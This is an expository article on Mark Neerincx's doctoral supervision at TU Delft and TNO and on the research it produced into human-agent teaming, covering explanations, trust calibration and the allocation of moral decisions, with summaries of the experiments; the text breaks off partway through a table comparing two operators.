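# Mark Neerincx's doctoral supervision and his influence on Dutch human-agent teaming research

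## Whom Neerincx supervised, and how TNO and Delft are connected

Mark Neerincx is a Dutch researcher who studies how people and intelligent machines can work together. He is both professor of human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and principal scientist for perceptual and cognitive systems at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. The organisers of VALE 2026, a workshop in Bremen, gave both titles in their profile of him and described his subject as the engineering of "ePartners", artificial agents with social, cognitive and affective behaviour that support people's performance, resilience and health.

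Neerincx explains the aim of this work on his TNO staff page, *Mark Neerincx*. Artificial agents process information and make decisions in fundamentally different ways from humans, which he sees as both an opportunity and a risk. He thinks an agent needs to reason about its own reasoning and learning, so that it can adjust to the people around it and both sides can keep learning throughout their lives. He asks natural, social and applied scientists to study people and agents in healthcare, safety and security, and defence as one collective whose members adapt to each other.

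### Teams, interdependence and patterns

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more artificial agents, either software or robots, working towards a shared goal. For example, a firefighter and a robot might search a damaged building for victims. The robot can enter rooms that are too hot for a person, but it cannot judge whether to risk sending a crew up a weak staircase. The firefighter can judge that, but needs the robot's readings to do so.

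Researchers call this interdependence, which means how much, and in what way, team members need each other's actions to do a task. It varies with the task. If the robot can clear rubble alone, the two can search separate rooms and barely communicate. But if the rubble is too heavy for either to move alone, each has to know where the other is and what the other will do next.

A design pattern is a reusable description of a recurring interaction problem and a tested way to solve it. In the rescue example, the problem might be a decision the robot should not make alone. The pattern could require the robot to stop, report the likely consequences of each option and wait for the firefighter. It would also record the drawback that waiting takes time a victim may not have. A designer of hospital software who faces the same problem can start from the same pattern.

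### How the joint post works

Every Dutch doctorate has a promotor, the professor formally responsible for it. Most also have a copromotor, a second supervisor who often guides the daily work. TNO does not award doctorates, so a TNO researcher who wants one needs a professor at a university. Neerincx's appointments at both TNO and Delft make this easier. A TNO employee can turn project work into thesis chapters and defend them at Delft, under a professor who knows the projects through his own work at TNO.

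Jasper van der Waa's career shows how closely TNO and Delft are connected. He was a doctoral student in Delft's Interactive Intelligence group, where Neerincx also works, and is now a researcher at TNO (TU Delft, *Jasper van der Waa*). In his thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), he developed and evaluated a set of explanations that an agent can give its human partners. The university's record of the thesis lists his affiliation as both TNO and Delft.

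Neerincx's supervision also linked TNO to doctoral research outside Delft. Marieke Peeters took her doctorate at Utrecht in 2014, with Neerincx as one of two promotors and Karel van den Bosch as copromotor. Both men held posts at TNO, while the other promotor came from neither TNO nor Delft.

### The supervision record

The best evidence for the older theses is the dissertation register of SIKS, the Dutch research school for information and knowledge systems, on Utrecht University's website. It lists Neerincx as promotor of five theses from 2006 to mid-2022, including Peeters's, but this is a minimum because the register is incomplete. It omits Myrthe Tielman's thesis, *A Virtual Agent for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* (2018), although Delft's own record names Neerincx as her promotor.

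University records name the supervisors of several later theses. VU Amsterdam lists Neerincx and Koen Hindriks as supervisors of Mike Ligthart's *Shaping the Child-Robot Relationship*, without saying which of them was promotor. At Delft, Neerincx and David Abbink were the promotors of van Zoelen's *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), a study of how people and machines adjust to each other over time. Neerincx and Catholijn Jonker were the promotors of Centeio Jorge's *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), about agents that estimate how far they can rely on a person.

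| Candidate | Thesis title or subject | University and date | Neerincx's role | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey Nagata | *User Assistance for Multitasking with Interruptions on a Mobile Device* | Utrecht, 12 October 2006 | Promotor | J. van den Berg (promotor), H. van Oostendorp (copromotor) |
| Marieke Peeters | *Personalized Educational Games* | Utrecht, 5 June 2014 | Promotor | J.-J. Ch. Meyer (promotor), K. van den Bosch (copromotor) |
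| J. Xu | *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots* | Delft, 14 December 2015 | Promotor | K. V. Hindriks, J. Broekens (copromotors) |
| Saskia Koldijk | *Context-Aware Support for Stress Self-Management* | Nijmegen, 10 October 2016 | Promotor | W. Kraaij (promotor) |
| A. Kayal | *Normative Social Applications* | Delft, 27 September 2017 | Promotor | M. B. van Riemsdijk, W. P. Brinkman (copromotors) |
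| Myrthe Tielman | *A Virtual Agent for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* | Delft, 25 January 2018 | Promotor | W. P. Brinkman (copromotor) |
| Rosemarijn Looije | Social robots for children | Delft, June 2019 | Supervisor, exact title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mike Ligthart | *Shaping the Child-Robot Relationship* | VU Amsterdam, 30 September 2022 | Supervisor | K. V. Hindriks (supervisor) |
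| Jasper van der Waa | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* | Delft, 2022 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Emma van Zoelen | *Human-Machine Co-Learning* | Delft, 2025 | Promotor | D. A. Abbink (promotor) |
| Carolina Centeio Jorge | *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* | Delft, 1 April 2026 | Promotor | C. M. Jonker (promotor), M. L. Tielman (copromotor) |
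| Ruben Verhagen | Explanation and moral decisions in human-agent teams | Delft, 2 April 2026 | Supervisor, exact title unconfirmed | M. L. Tielman (copromotor) |

University records list Neerincx as promotor of eight theses and supervisor of a ninth. Adding Looije and Verhagen brings the count to eleven. The true number may be higher, since his profile on TU Delft's research portal, *M.A. Neerincx*, lists 19 supervised works but does not state how many are doctorates.

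Xu, Kayal and Tielman were the only three of the nine for whom he was the sole promotor. He shared responsibility for the other six with a second professor, often from a different field or university. Abbink, for instance, belongs to Delft's faculty of mechanical engineering. Those six theses may therefore reflect the second professor's thinking as well as Neerincx's.

The Delft record of van der Waa's thesis lists no supervisors, so it is unclear whether Neerincx supervised him. After the defence, a short TU Delft news item, *This is how AI explains it well* (2022), listed van der Waa, Jonker, Neerincx and Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO as contacts. The last three may well have been his supervisors, but a list of contacts does not establish it. Van der Waa and Neerincx did publish a comparison of rule-based and example-based explanations in 2021, together with Elisabeth Nieuwburg and Anita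 Cremers.

Tjeerd Schoonderwoerd, a TNO researcher, appears to be a colleague and co-author of Neerincx rather than his doctoral student. He is the first author of a 2021 paper on explanations in clinical decision support, which he wrote with Wiard Jorritsma, Neerincx and van den Bosch. No evidence was found of a doctorate under Neerincx, and the SIKS register has no entry for Schoonderwoerd between 2006 and mid-2022. The register has gaps, so this does not rule one out.

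A. Neerincx of Utrecht University, who also studies robots for children, is a different researcher from Mark Neerincx, and her papers do not belong to this record.

### The second generation and the other supervisors

Tielman is the clearest example of a doctoral candidate under Neerincx who later became a supervisor in the same research group. She defended her thesis in January 2018 and stayed in, or returned to, Delft's faculty of electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science. In April 2026 she was copromotor at the defences of Centeio Jorge and Verhagen, held on consecutive days.

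This supports the case for Neerincx's influence, but a copromotor often guides the daily work, so some of what looks like his influence on the youngest researchers may be Tielman's. She had also learned from her own copromotor, Willem-Paul Brinkman, who had been Kayal's copromotor a few months earlier. Van der Waa moved in the other direction, from a Delft doctorate to research at TNO.

Hindriks has worked with Neerincx for longer than most. He was copromotor of Xu's thesis on robot body language while at Delft, and by 2022 he was a professor at VU Amsterdam, where he and Neerincx supervised Ligthart. TU Delft lists 43 research items that Neerincx shares with Hindriks and 29 that he shares with Joost Broekens, Xu's other copromotor. At least two senior researchers have therefore contributed to the work on robots and children.

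Jonker's role is clearer in the work on teams, where she was joint promotor of Centeio Jorge and one of the contacts for van der Waa's research. Van den Bosch and van Diggelen have a similar role at TNO, and neither was a doctoral student of Neerincx. Utrecht University lists van Diggelen's 2007 thesis, on how agents with different vocabularies can come to understand each other, under John-Jules Meyer, who later co-supervised Peeters.

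Meyer also supervised Maaike Harbers's 2011 thesis, *Explaining Agent Behavior in Virtual Training*, with van den Bosch as copromotor. Neerincx is not listed as a supervisor. TNO thus had a route to a Dutch doctorate on explainable agents outside Neerincx's chair eleven years before van der Waa's. Others were also building the Dutch field that Neerincx joined, including its work on trust. Peter-Paul van Maanen defended a thesis on models of trust and attention in human-computer teams at VU Amsterdam in 2010, under Jan Treur and Tibor Bosse.

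### A shared outlook and shared methods

Peeters, van Diggelen, van den Bosch, Neerincx and three co-authors set out a common position in *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (2021), which TNO lists among Neerincx's top publications. The paper distinguishes three views of AI. On a technology-centred view, machines will outperform people in every area, and superintelligence is the main danger. On a human-centred view, people will remain superior in social matters, and the danger is that designers neglect this. The paper builds on a third view, which locates intelligence in the collective of people and machines. On this view, the danger is that the whole system has effects nobody can easily oversee, even when each component works as intended.

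If intelligence belongs to the collective, testing the agent alone cannot show whether the team will perform well. The methods that Neerincx and his colleagues share all try to include the team in both design and testing.

Socio-cognitive engineering is the oldest of these methods. The designer first lays a foundation by describing the demands of the users' situation, the relevant knowledge about human behaviour, and the possibilities of the technology. The designer uses this to write a specification that links every function of the agent to a claim about its effect on the user, including possible harm. The designer then builds a prototype and tests the claims with people. If a claim fails, the designer returns to the specification, or to the foundation if the mistake is there. In 2019 Neerincx and a large group of European colleagues published an application of the method to a robotic partner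 for children with diabetes.

Tielman's thesis follows a similar order. She first established the general design of an agent that supports people through trauma therapy at home. She then studied separate functions, such as asking questions that draw out more detail of a memory, and constraints, such as how the agent responds to a risk situation. Finally, former patients assessed the complete system. Studying functions separately can show which one caused a disappointing result, which would be unclear from a single test of the finished system.

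Van Diggelen, Neerincx and their colleagues extended the design pattern from a single interaction to a whole team. A team design pattern shows, often in a simple drawing, who does which work, who supervises whom, and the resulting benefits and drawbacks. In the rescue example, one drawing would show the firefighter approving each of the robot's moves, and another would show the robot searching alone and calling for help. Firefighters and an engineer can compare the two before anyone writes software.

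Patterns are a recurring subject of the doctorates. Ligthart developed nineteen for conversations between children and robots: six for making up a story together, five for helping children talk about themselves, and eight for letting the robot use its memory of earlier sessions. Schoonderwoerd and his co-authors developed patterns for explanations to clinicians. Van Zoelen instead looked for collaboration patterns that emerge while people and machines work together, and that a designer could not have written down in advance.

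The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a school, because architects and software engineers used design patterns long before, and other Dutch groups adopted them independently. For example, Utrecht University lists two pattern-based theses on educational games, by Sebastian Kelle in 2012 and Birgit Schmitz in 2014, both supervised by Marcus Specht of the Open University. Applying patterns to human-agent teams is more distinctive than using patterns at all.

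MATRX, a software package from TNO, provides the test environment. Researchers use it to build a simplified world on a grid, place software agents in it and let a person take part through a web browser. At each small time step, every agent receives what it can perceive and chooses an action, and the software logs the result. A researcher can change one thing, such as whether the robot gives reasons for its advice, while keeping the building, the victims and the time limit the same. Verhagen and his colleagues ran simulated search-and-rescue tasks this way. The simulation allows this control but is less realistic than an actual rescue, because participants sit at a screen, face no smoke and know that a poor decision won't kill anyone.

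### Why the studies are hard to compare

Results from different studies can be hard to combine even when the studies share an environment. Verhagen, Neerincx, Yang and Tielman address this problem in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), which is in the publication list on TU Delft's *M.A. Neerincx* page. They start by observing that machines still face considerable obstacles to becoming effective teammates. Many researchers develop and test methods to remove those obstacles, but their studies are difficult to compare.

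Neerincx's recent publications illustrate the difficulty. TU Delft lists work on moral decisions in firefighting, on a person and a robot learning to hand over an object, and on how interdependence affects trust. All of it falls under human-machine teaming, but the tasks have little in common. If explanations raised trust in one experiment and left it unchanged in another, the explanations might differ in quality. But participants in the first experiment might also have needed the robot to finish, while those in the second could ignore it. Or one team of researchers might have measured trust with a questionnaire and the other by how often people followed advice.

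The 2025 paper covers definitions, challenges and future directions, of which the definitions matter most for comparing studies. If one group uses "transparency" for an agent that discloses its plan and another uses it for an agent that gives reasons for the plan, their results can conflict without either being wrong. Agreed terms would expose the mismatch, but tasks would still differ, so researchers would also need to report how much team members depended on each other and repeat experiments at several levels of interdependence. MATRX makes such repetition easy, provided that other groups adopt the same tasks and measures.

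## Explanations: what an agent should tell its human teammate

### Disclosing and clarifying

An agent can report what it is doing without explaining why. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a thesis that names Neerincx as promotor, treats reporting and explaining as separate design tasks. It defines transparency as disclosing information, such as a goal or a decision, and explainability as clarifying that information by giving its cause or relating it to something else the agent knows.

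A rescue robot is being transparent when it reports that the east corridor is blocked and that it will use the west one. Its firefighter teammate can act on the report but has to guess whether fire, rubble or a locked door is in the way. If the robot adds that its wheels cannot get over the rubble in the east corridor, it has also explained its decision. The firefighter then knows that people may still get through, and can predict that the robot will avoid rubble elsewhere.

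Verhagen calls a system interpretable if the user can work out a meaning from what it discloses, and understandable if the user also knows how the disclosed facts relate to each other, which takes less effort than guessing. Designers decide how transparent and explainable an agent is, but only tests with users can show whether people can interpret or understand it.

Disclosure alone lets a person overrule or redirect the robot. Verhagen argues that people also need reasons if they are to contest a decision, check it or trace its cause. For example, a firefighter who knows only that the corridor is blocked can order the robot back, but would need to know that rubble is the reason to object that a crew cleared it ten minutes ago. This is plausible, but it follows from the definitions and still needs testing. The framework also leaves out people who wrongly believe they understand the system.

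### Rules against examples

In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), a study of explainable AI (XAI), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues found that people's sense of understanding can be a poor guide to what they know. Neerincx and his three co-authors, who all worked at TNO, compared two common kinds of explanation in two experiments, each with 45 people.

Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system gave them advice based on factors such as sleep, temperature and planned exercise. One group received rules with the advice, another received examples, and a third received no explanation.

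Both kinds of explanation compared the advice with an alternative. A rule-based explanation might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation might be that a lower dose proved right yesterday at 7 degrees, while a normal dose proved right two months ago at 31. Users can read the system's threshold in the rule but have to infer it from the examples, so the researchers expected rules to improve understanding. They expected examples to be more persuasive because they show the system being right.

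The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants saw 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice and picked which of three factors had decided it. People who had received rules were better at picking the factor than either of the other groups, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. The task may have been too easy to reveal further differences, since people without explanations already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

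The rules group also rated its own understanding higher than the group without explanations did. But across participants these ratings did not correlate significantly with either test score, so a questionnaire alone would have made the rules look better than they were.

In the second experiment, with new participants, the system's advice was wrong in a third of cases because some of its thresholds were incorrect. For instance, it took high temperatures into account only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Participants learned after each practice case whether their decision had been correct, so they could discover when to ignore the advice.

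Both explanation groups followed the advice more often than the group without explanations, whether or not it was correct. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), and the researchers had excluded one participant from the rules group who rarely followed the advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved decisions. The small gains in accuracy are weak evidence that explanations helped people spot errors, because when advice is right two times in three, simply following it more often raises accuracy a little.

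The study is limited because its participants were healthy people making imaginary decisions, and because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of generating them from a working AI system. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results also cannot show whether better understanding protects someone from being persuaded by bad advice.

This is also an early result about fixed explanations. Several participants wanted to know why a rule held, but the system could not explain this. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed interactive explanations as a next step. Current language models can answer follow-up questions, but neither experiment tested this ability.

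### Explanation patterns for clinicians

People without medical training can show whether an explanation is clear, but not what a doctor needs to know. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) asked doctors directly. They developed a three-part procedure called DoReMi and applied it to a system that helps diagnose children.

The procedure begins with domain analysis, in which designers find out who will use the system, for which tasks, and why they might want explanations. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues searched the medical literature and listed 20 pieces of information that could help explain a diagnosis, including evidence against it, other possible diagnoses, similar cases and the system's certainty.

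The next step is requirements elicitation, in which users indicate what they need. Six paediatricians, averaging almost 19 years of experience, read about a fictitious seven-year-old girl with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They rated how important each piece of information would be for explaining the diagnosis to a colleague or a parent. They considered both listeners who agreed and those who disagreed, since someone who disagrees may need different information. The paediatricians then saw a positive and a negative diagnosis from the imagined system and indicated what they would want to ask it.

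In the last part, interaction design, designers look for an existing design pattern that meets each need, and create and test a new one if they find none. Each pattern includes what the user needs to know, an example screen and the reasons for the design. The team produced 12 patterns and tested them with users in a mock-up.

The pattern for certainty shows why the reasons matter. The team first planned to display the probability that a diagnosis was correct. But a doctor might take 50% for a random guess, or assume that anything below 50% meant another diagnosis was more likely. With several possible diagnoses, the leading one can be well ahead of the rest at 40%. The team replaced the percentage with a five-point scale in ordinary language, which is closer to how a colleague would offer a best guess while admitting some doubt.

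Another pattern lets the doctor select an alternative diagnosis and see the rules that separate it from the system's choice. Its design came from earlier work by van der Waa, a clear example of a technique passing between TNO colleagues. In the insulin experiments, rules of this kind helped people name the decisive factor but did not significantly improve their decisions, so doctors may want such an explanation and find it clear without diagnosing any better.

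The first user study had only six participants, all from one region of the Netherlands, and used one invented patient. The paediatricians were also unfamiliar with diagnostic support systems, so their needs might change after months of using one. Even so, the procedure involved clinicians more than most comparable research does. In a 2025 review of 11 studies, Van Dort of Amsterdam UMC found that only four involved users at several stages of design.

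Whether explanations help in real clinics is still uncertain. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) concluded that researchers had not tested this enough. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, *Formalizing explanation design through interaction patterns in human-AI decision support* (Maathuis, Kolkman and colleagues, 2025) also took a pattern-based approach.

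Neerincx's co-authors used the term "transparent" in different ways. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it without further explanation. In the same year, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman defined transparency as disclosure.

### When the person and the robot need each other

A doctor who receives advice still makes the diagnosis alone, but in a rescue team the robot also acts, so the person has to keep track of it. In an experiment first published in 2022, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman tested whether the value of explanations depends on how interdependent the human and the agent are.

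Their 72 participants worked with a virtual robot in MATRX, the simulated grid world. Each person and robot had ten minutes to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order. Every participant did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it needed the person's help.

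The researchers divided participants among four versions of the robot:

- The silent robot sent messages only to ask for help.
- The transparent robot reported its actions, findings and decisions.
- The explainable robot added a short reason each time, such as that it was searching an area because it was the closest one left.
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and dropped less important messages when under five minutes remained.

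The researchers measured awareness of the robot by pausing the task twice and asking questions such as where the robot was and which victims it had found. They measured reliance as the share of victims that the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. Each trust or reliance figure in the table is the chance that a random score from that group is higher than a random score from the whole sample, so 0.5 is average.

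| Robot | Trust | Reliance | Awareness, low interdependence | Awareness, high interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.23 | 0.39 | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 0.59 | 0.48 | 42% | 59% |
| Explainable | 0.58 | 0.54 | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.59 | 44% | 69% |

People trusted the three robots that communicated much more than the silent one, but adding reasons made no detectable difference. The same was true of how well people felt they understood the robot. Explanations did not measurably increase workload either, which had been one of the main concerns about them.

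Reasons mattered more for awareness when interdependence was high, because only then was the explainable robot alone in producing significantly higher awareness than the silent one. At low interdependence, people with the silent robot scored about as well as they would have by guessing among the five possible answers that most questions had. Their score rose to 56% when they had to work closely with it. Verhagen suggests that people pay more attention to a teammate they depend on. Some of the rise may also be due to the questions, since three of the eight differed between the tasks. Two of the new ones were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and the silent robot's requests for help gave clues to the answers.

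Each additional percentage point of awareness was also associated with a rise in team performance of 0.10 points at low interdependence and 0.27 points at high interdependence, though this correlation does not establish that awareness caused the improvement. Trust had no significant association with performance. High interdependence lowered trust, reliance and performance, and raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 on a 100-point scale.

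The results for reliance resemble those of the insulin study. People relied more on the explainable robot than on the silent one, although the difference between the explainable and transparent robots was not significant. But the insulin system was often wrong, so following it could lead to a bad decision. The rescue robot was slow and had limited abilities, but it did not give false information, so leaving a victim to it could be a sensible division of work.

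Verhagen recruited participants through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and all but one were under 35. They worked online with a robot that had no physical body. The high-interdependence task also combined shared work with a less capable robot, so the robot's limitations, rather than interdependence itself, may have lowered trust.

### Adapting explanations to the person

The adaptive robot based its explanations on the time and on what it had already explained. It had no information about whether the person was overloaded or distrustful. Verhagen therefore proposed that an agent build a model of its user and adjust its explanations accordingly.

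Verhagen, Neerincx, Tielman and two co-authors took up this idea in a 2023 paper on adapting explanations to a user's trust, workload and performance, listed on TU Delft's *R.S. (Ruben) Verhagen MSc* page. A user who distrusts the agent may need more reasons, while an overloaded user may need fewer. A user can be both distrustful and overloaded, so the designer has to decide which problem to prioritize.

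Full explanations did not make the work measurably harder in the earlier experiment, which weakens the case for adapting them to workload, at least in that task. Adaptation also relies on the agent's estimate of the person's state. If the agent mistakes concentration for overload, it may withhold a reason when the person needs it. Verhagen's later robot system avoids this problem by letting users choose how much information to see.

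### TEAMS, a robot system for firefighting

In May 2025 the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade first used its remote-controlled robot at a fire, in a large shop. It entered areas where hazardous substances made it too dangerous to send people. But steering a robot by camera becomes difficult in smoke and gives firefighters another task. Verhagen worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade on an alternative, TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching).

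The firefighters said they most wanted a robot that could navigate more independently. They were willing to recognise victims and objects themselves and preferred active control to full autonomy. They also wanted the robot to map a building while moving through it, so that mapping would not delay the mission.

In TEAMS, the robot builds a map with a laser scanner, and the user marks doors, victims and obstacles on it. The software then gives every nearby square on the map a score between 0 and 1 for how useful it would be to go there. The score depends on travel time, clutter along the route, and distances to doors, victims and obstacles.

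The software calculates the score with fuzzy logic, a method that treats a word such as "close" as a matter of degree. A door three metres away can count as partly close and partly at a medium distance, so a small change in distance does not cause a sudden jump in the score. The researchers wrote 22 rules based on discussions with firefighters. One rule gives a very high score to a place that the robot can reach quickly and that is close to both a door and a victim.

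The robot proposes the three places with the highest scores. The user picks one, the robot drives there by itself, and the process starts again. For the three best and three worst options, a chart shows the travel time, clutter and distances that the software actually used to calculate the scores, so the user can see why one place scored higher than another. Users can hide the worst options and some other details.

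Four non-experts tried both TEAMS and remote control by joystick. The course was a mock-up built from moving boxes, with waste bins standing in for victims. The researchers blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. Participants sat facing away from the course and had up to 15 minutes with each system.

| Median result | Remote control | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
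| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

TEAMS was safer but much slower, a serious drawback for firefighters who had asked for a system that would not delay them. All four participants nevertheless felt they had more control with TEAMS, and most found remote control more frustrating. Three said TEAMS took more practice, and participants also wanted a simpler interface. They may have preferred TEAMS partly because the joystick for remote control was clumsy. It moved the robot in short, fixed steps, and the researchers had not tuned it.

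Four people are too few for firm conclusions, and moving boxes poorly simulate a burning building. Another 26 non-experts and one domain expert judged the two systems from screen recordings, so no professional operated either system in the evaluation. Verhagen concludes that TEAMS needs better software, a more refined design and user training.

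## Trust and moral decisions in human-agent teams

### Matching trust to performance

People may follow a robot into a mistake if they trust it too much, and will leave it unused if they trust it too little. Trust calibration is the process of matching a person's trust in an agent to the agent's trustworthiness. In a NATO presentation, Neerincx named transparency, explanations, experience sharing and work agreements as means of calibration. Verhagen worked with Neerincx, Tielman and Alexandra Marcu to study another possible influence, the way a person and an agent divide their work.

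Eighty people, most of them aged 18 to 24, searched for victims with a virtual robot in MATRX. It rained three times, and before each downpour the robot advised the person to take shelter or carry on. Anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until the rain stopped. The robot's first and third pieces of advice were right, but the second time it predicted light rain and told people to carry on. When the rain turned out to be heavy, the robot apologised and explained its error. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each downpour.

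| How the team worked | Trust after first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, each able to do every task | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Separately, robot clearing obstacles and person rescuing victims | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Alone or together, with joint work four times faster | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
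| Always together | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell in every group after the bad advice and then partly recovered. In the two groups that worked separately, final trust did not differ significantly from initial trust. In the two groups with joint work, it stayed below the initial level, which is reasonable for a robot that had been wrong one time in three. Trust in those groups also followed the robot's running accuracy (100%, then 50%, then 67%) more closely. Verhagen sees this as first evidence that joint action makes trust calibration more accurate, perhaps because relying on a partner feels riskier when you have to act together.

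The evidence is weak. Trust rose and fell with accuracy, but this correlation does not show that trust was ever at the right level, and the groups' trust did not differ significantly at any of the three points. The accuracy figure covers only the weather advice. People who carried victims with the robot had seen it do that job properly, so their lasting loss of trust may have been an overreaction to an unrelated mistake. Joint action also did not measurably change how often people followed good advice and ignored bad advice. Verhagen points out that participants could not judge the robot's accuracy when the first advice came, whereas they rated their trust after learning how each piece of advice had turned out.

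### How an agent judges a person

A robot that shares the work also needs to know when it can rely on its human teammate. Centeio Jorge uses the term "artificial trust" for an agent's reasoning about a person's trustworthiness. In this model, a trustworthy teammate is both competent and willing to do a task. The inner qualities that matter depend on the task, and if success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only relevant one. An agent cannot observe punctuality directly, so it has to infer it from what the person does.

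Suppose a robot needs a firefighter's help to lift a beam at an agreed time, and the firefighter has already been late twice. The robot should now trust the firefighter less for this task, though not for treating a burn. It also needs to know the reason for the delays, because clearing a path will help if the firefighter could not get through the rubble in time, which is a problem of competence, but not if the firefighter chose to search another room first, which is a problem of willingness.

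Centeio Jorge found that people working with an agent often choose tasks by weighing the reward against the time and effort required. Because it may be hard for an agent to infer this from behaviour, Centeio Jorge suggests that it ask people directly what they are able and willing to do.

In one of the thesis's studies, people wanted a robot to consider their preferences when dividing up the work, but only in non-critical situations. When the work was urgent or the stakes were high, they cared most about efficiency. This limits the role of willingness in allocating rescue tasks, but a rescue robot would still need to predict whether its teammate will turn up.

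Centeio Jorge warns that a machine with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy, and considers the danger especially pressing in defence. Two propositions defended with the thesis are that models of human behaviour have no ground truth, and that an agent's trust in a person affects the person's trust in the agent. If both are right, a robot that misjudges its teammate may lose that teammate's trust and have no ground truth to correct the mistake against.

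### Who makes the moral decision

Another of Centeio Jorge's propositions is that more human oversight demands more effort from the user. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions warrant that effort, most obviously those that affect people's lives, rights or welfare.

Meaningful human control, an idea that came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing requires that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designed it or works with it, and who understands both what it may do and their own moral responsibility for that. If a robot leaves a victim behind and nobody involved could have known that it might, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

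Dynamic task allocation means dividing decisions between the human and the agent during the work. In the version that researchers at TNO and Delft have studied most, the agent estimates how morally sensitive each decision is. It makes the less sensitive decisions itself and passes the others to the person, who can overrule this division. A firefighting robot might choose its own route through a building but ask a firefighter whether to send in a crew. The robot may mistake a moral decision for a routine one, in which case the firefighter has to notice without being asked.

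Neerincx helped to develop this approach as a co-author of *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020), with van der Waa, van Diggelen, Jonker and others. The paper used team design patterns to describe how people and agents could share moral decisions.

### Medical experts and three team designs

In a study published a year later, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) presented three such patterns to health care professionals. Neerincx is not an author, and most of those who are, including van den Bosch and van Diggelen, worked at TNO, so the study is better evidence of a shared TNO programme than of his personal influence.

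Seven experts took part. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. In a simulated pandemic, they sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited. Each expert first worked alone and then tried the three designs in the same order:

- With decision support, the agent gave advice and the expert made every decision.
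- With dynamic task allocation, the agent divided the patients between itself and the expert, who could change the division.
- With supervised autonomy, the agent made every decision, and the expert could only watch and ask for explanations.

In the second and third designs, the agent used values the expert had given in a short questionnaire. It scored each patient 1, 2 or 3 for mild, average or severe symptoms, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference the expert had stated about age, profession, gender or family. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score below 1.5 meant home. If an expert gave priority to people under 60 and to people with children, a 45-year-old parent with average symptoms scored 2.5 and qualified for intensive care. A childless 70-year-old with the same symptoms scored 1.5 and went to the ward. When two patients tied for the last bed, the agent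 in the second design left both to the expert, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to whoever came first.

The experts felt they had adequate control with decision support, and three of the seven liked it best. Only six tried dynamic task allocation, because of a technical fault. They valued being able to overrule the agent, but most found it hard to keep an overview. Although the design was meant to save them work, they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because its decisions used up beds that their own patients might need.

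All seven experts were uncomfortable with supervised autonomy and did not feel responsible for what the agent decided. More generally, van der Waa and colleagues found that experts felt in control when the consequences of a decision showed quickly, and felt less control and responsibility when they came much later. Delay may not be the only reason, because under supervised autonomy the experts also lost the power to step in. They could influence the agent only by answering the questionnaire beforehand or revising it for the next round. The fixed order of the designs makes these causes even harder to separate.

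The experts made little use of the agents' explanations, although they called them useful when asked afterwards. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest time pressure or too much trust in the agent as possible reasons. Several experts asked for pictures instead of text. Only seven people were interviewed, so it is unclear how common these reactions are, but an explanation meant to help someone step in is of no use if there is no time to read it.

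### Measuring control

Designers who have to ensure meaningful human control need a way to tell whether they have achieved it. Verhagen concentrated on tracing, partly because of a philosophical objection to tracking. The objection is that the facts that give someone a moral reason to act are the same for everybody, so a robot's response to those facts cannot show which person is responsible for it.

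Verhagen started from an existing method called the cascade approach. An evaluator scores how much operational control the human and the robot exert, how involved the human is, how well the human understands and can interact with the robot, and how well the human understands their moral responsibility. The higher of the two scores for operational control counts. After that, each step can only keep or lower the running score, so one serious weakness is enough to bring down the result. Verhagen gives the example of two operators:

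| Score | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 3 | 3 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot | 4 | 2 |
| Ability to interact with the robot | 0 | 2 |
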